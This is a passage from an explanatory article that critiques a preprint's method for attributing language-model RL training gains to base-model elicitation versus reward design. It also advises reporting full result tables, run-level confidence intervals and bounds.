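The three terms also don't separate the base model from the reward. Each compares two treatments of one base model, and the elicitation term is the effect of replacing a random reward with a majority-vote reward, which carries a lot of information about correctness. The split also depends on the choice of intermediate reward. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the figures from Shao and colleagues give a null effect of 21.4 points, elicitation of 5.7 and reward design of 2.0, so reward design is 26% of the difference in score between training with the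 true reward and training with a random one. If the format-only reward replaces majority voting, elicitation becomes −7.6 points and reward design 15.3, which is 199% of the same difference.

Another weakness is that Gao's simulator fixes the null effect, meaning the effect of random reward, near zero. Real experiments disagree most about this term. It is by far the largest in Shao and colleagues' results, but Chen and colleagues note that other researchers found no consistent improvement from random rewards, and sometimes harm.

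#### How strong is the evidence from real models?

Gao's work is a single-author preprint, and most of its results come from the simulator, including its "re-audits" of two published findings. These attribute 98% of one gain to elicitation and 118% of the other to reward design. Gao simulated model types meant to resemble the published models rather than retraining the models themselves. Gao also calls the second gain dominated by reward design, but the share, calculated as the paper defines it, is 0.87, below the paper's threshold of 0.90.

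One check tested a real language model with a billion parameters on 24 problems from GSM8K. Its average accuracy on a single answer was 35.4%. Choosing the most common of several answers raised this to 45.8%, and using a verifier to choose raised it to 70.8%. If the gain from choosing the most common answer is counted as elicitation, elicitation makes up 29% of the total gain. But both methods only select among finished answers, which involves no training, and the gain counted as elicitation amounts to two and a half problems.

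Gao also trained two small models with GRPO for 80 steps and tested them on 50 problems:

| Model | Frozen | Random | Majority vote | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 44% | 44% | 48% | 58% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 50% | 48% | 46% | 52% |

Gao takes this to confirm that elicitation helps a model with a strong prior (Qwen) and hurts one with a weak prior (Llama). The evidence is that Qwen solved two more problems and Llama solved one fewer. The reward-design shares of 71% and 150% rest on similarly small counts. Gao acknowledges noise of a few points and relies on the sign of each term instead of its size, but that much noise can easily reverse these signs.

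The labels are also doubtful. Gao recommends estimating the strength of the prior from single-attempt accuracy. Llama was more accurate than Qwen before training, at 50% against 44%, so by that measure the model that majority voting made worse had the stronger prior. Gao also advises treating work on the reward as a low priority when the prior strength is at least 0.65, and as a high priority when it is 0.35 or less. Neither real model falls in either range, so these runs don't test those thresholds.

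Gao ran a factorial experiment in the simulator, with three factors at two levels each, to test whether the effects of the prior and the reward simply add up. The interaction between the two was −0.089, which Gao reports as a ratio of 0.385 after dividing 0.089 by the larger main effect, 0.231. The paper's stated definition uses the smaller main effect, about 0.09, which gives a ratio of 0.98. The corrected ratio strengthens Gao's conclusion that the effects are not additive, because it shows that the interaction is about as large as the smaller main effect. It also makes any fixed percentage for either factor harder to defend.

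### What to report instead of a percentage

The most useful result is the full table, with the rate for each base model under each reward, the number of runs and an interval for each rate. For the invented example, a researcher would report that the reward raised the behaviour by 10 percentage points in one model and 50 in the other, an interaction of 40 points. Giving the interaction in log-odds as well would show whether it depends on the scale. Readers can then calculate the comparison they need, including any of the shares above.

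Confidence intervals should reflect differences between training runs, not only the number of test questions. Suppose each cell has five runs and the rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 6 points. The standard error is then 2.7 points for the average in each cell, 3.8 for the effect of the reward in one model, and 5.4 for the interaction, which combines all four cells. An estimated interaction of 40 points would have a 95% interval of about 29 to 51, but if the estimate were 9 points, the true interaction could easily be zero. Estimating an interaction as precisely as a single effect takes twice as many runs in every cell. Using the same prompts and random seeds across conditions can reduce the noise.

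Sometimes the data support only a bound on an effect. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compares two rewards for writing Python programs. One uses the original tests from the MBPP problem set, which accept some wrong programs, and the other uses stricter tests. Zhang registered the design in advance and kept the tasks, seeds and amount of computation identical. The abstract reports the average effect on held-out problems as a bound, using a non-inferiority test, which checks whether one condition is worse than another by more than a stated margin. A bound is more informative than a report of no significant difference because it shows how large the effect could still be.

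Bounds are also the right answer when a cell is missing. Suppose nobody had trained the weak model in the invented example with the reward, so that its 20% rate were unknown. The base model's effect without the reward would still be 20 points, but its effect with the reward could be anywhere from −20 to 80 points. If the researcher assumes that the reward does not make the behaviour rarer in the weak model, and that the weak model trained with the reward would not show the behaviour more often than the strong one, the range narrows to between 0 and 70 points. The base model's Shapley share could then be anywhere from 14% to 64%, and only training the missing model would narrow it further.
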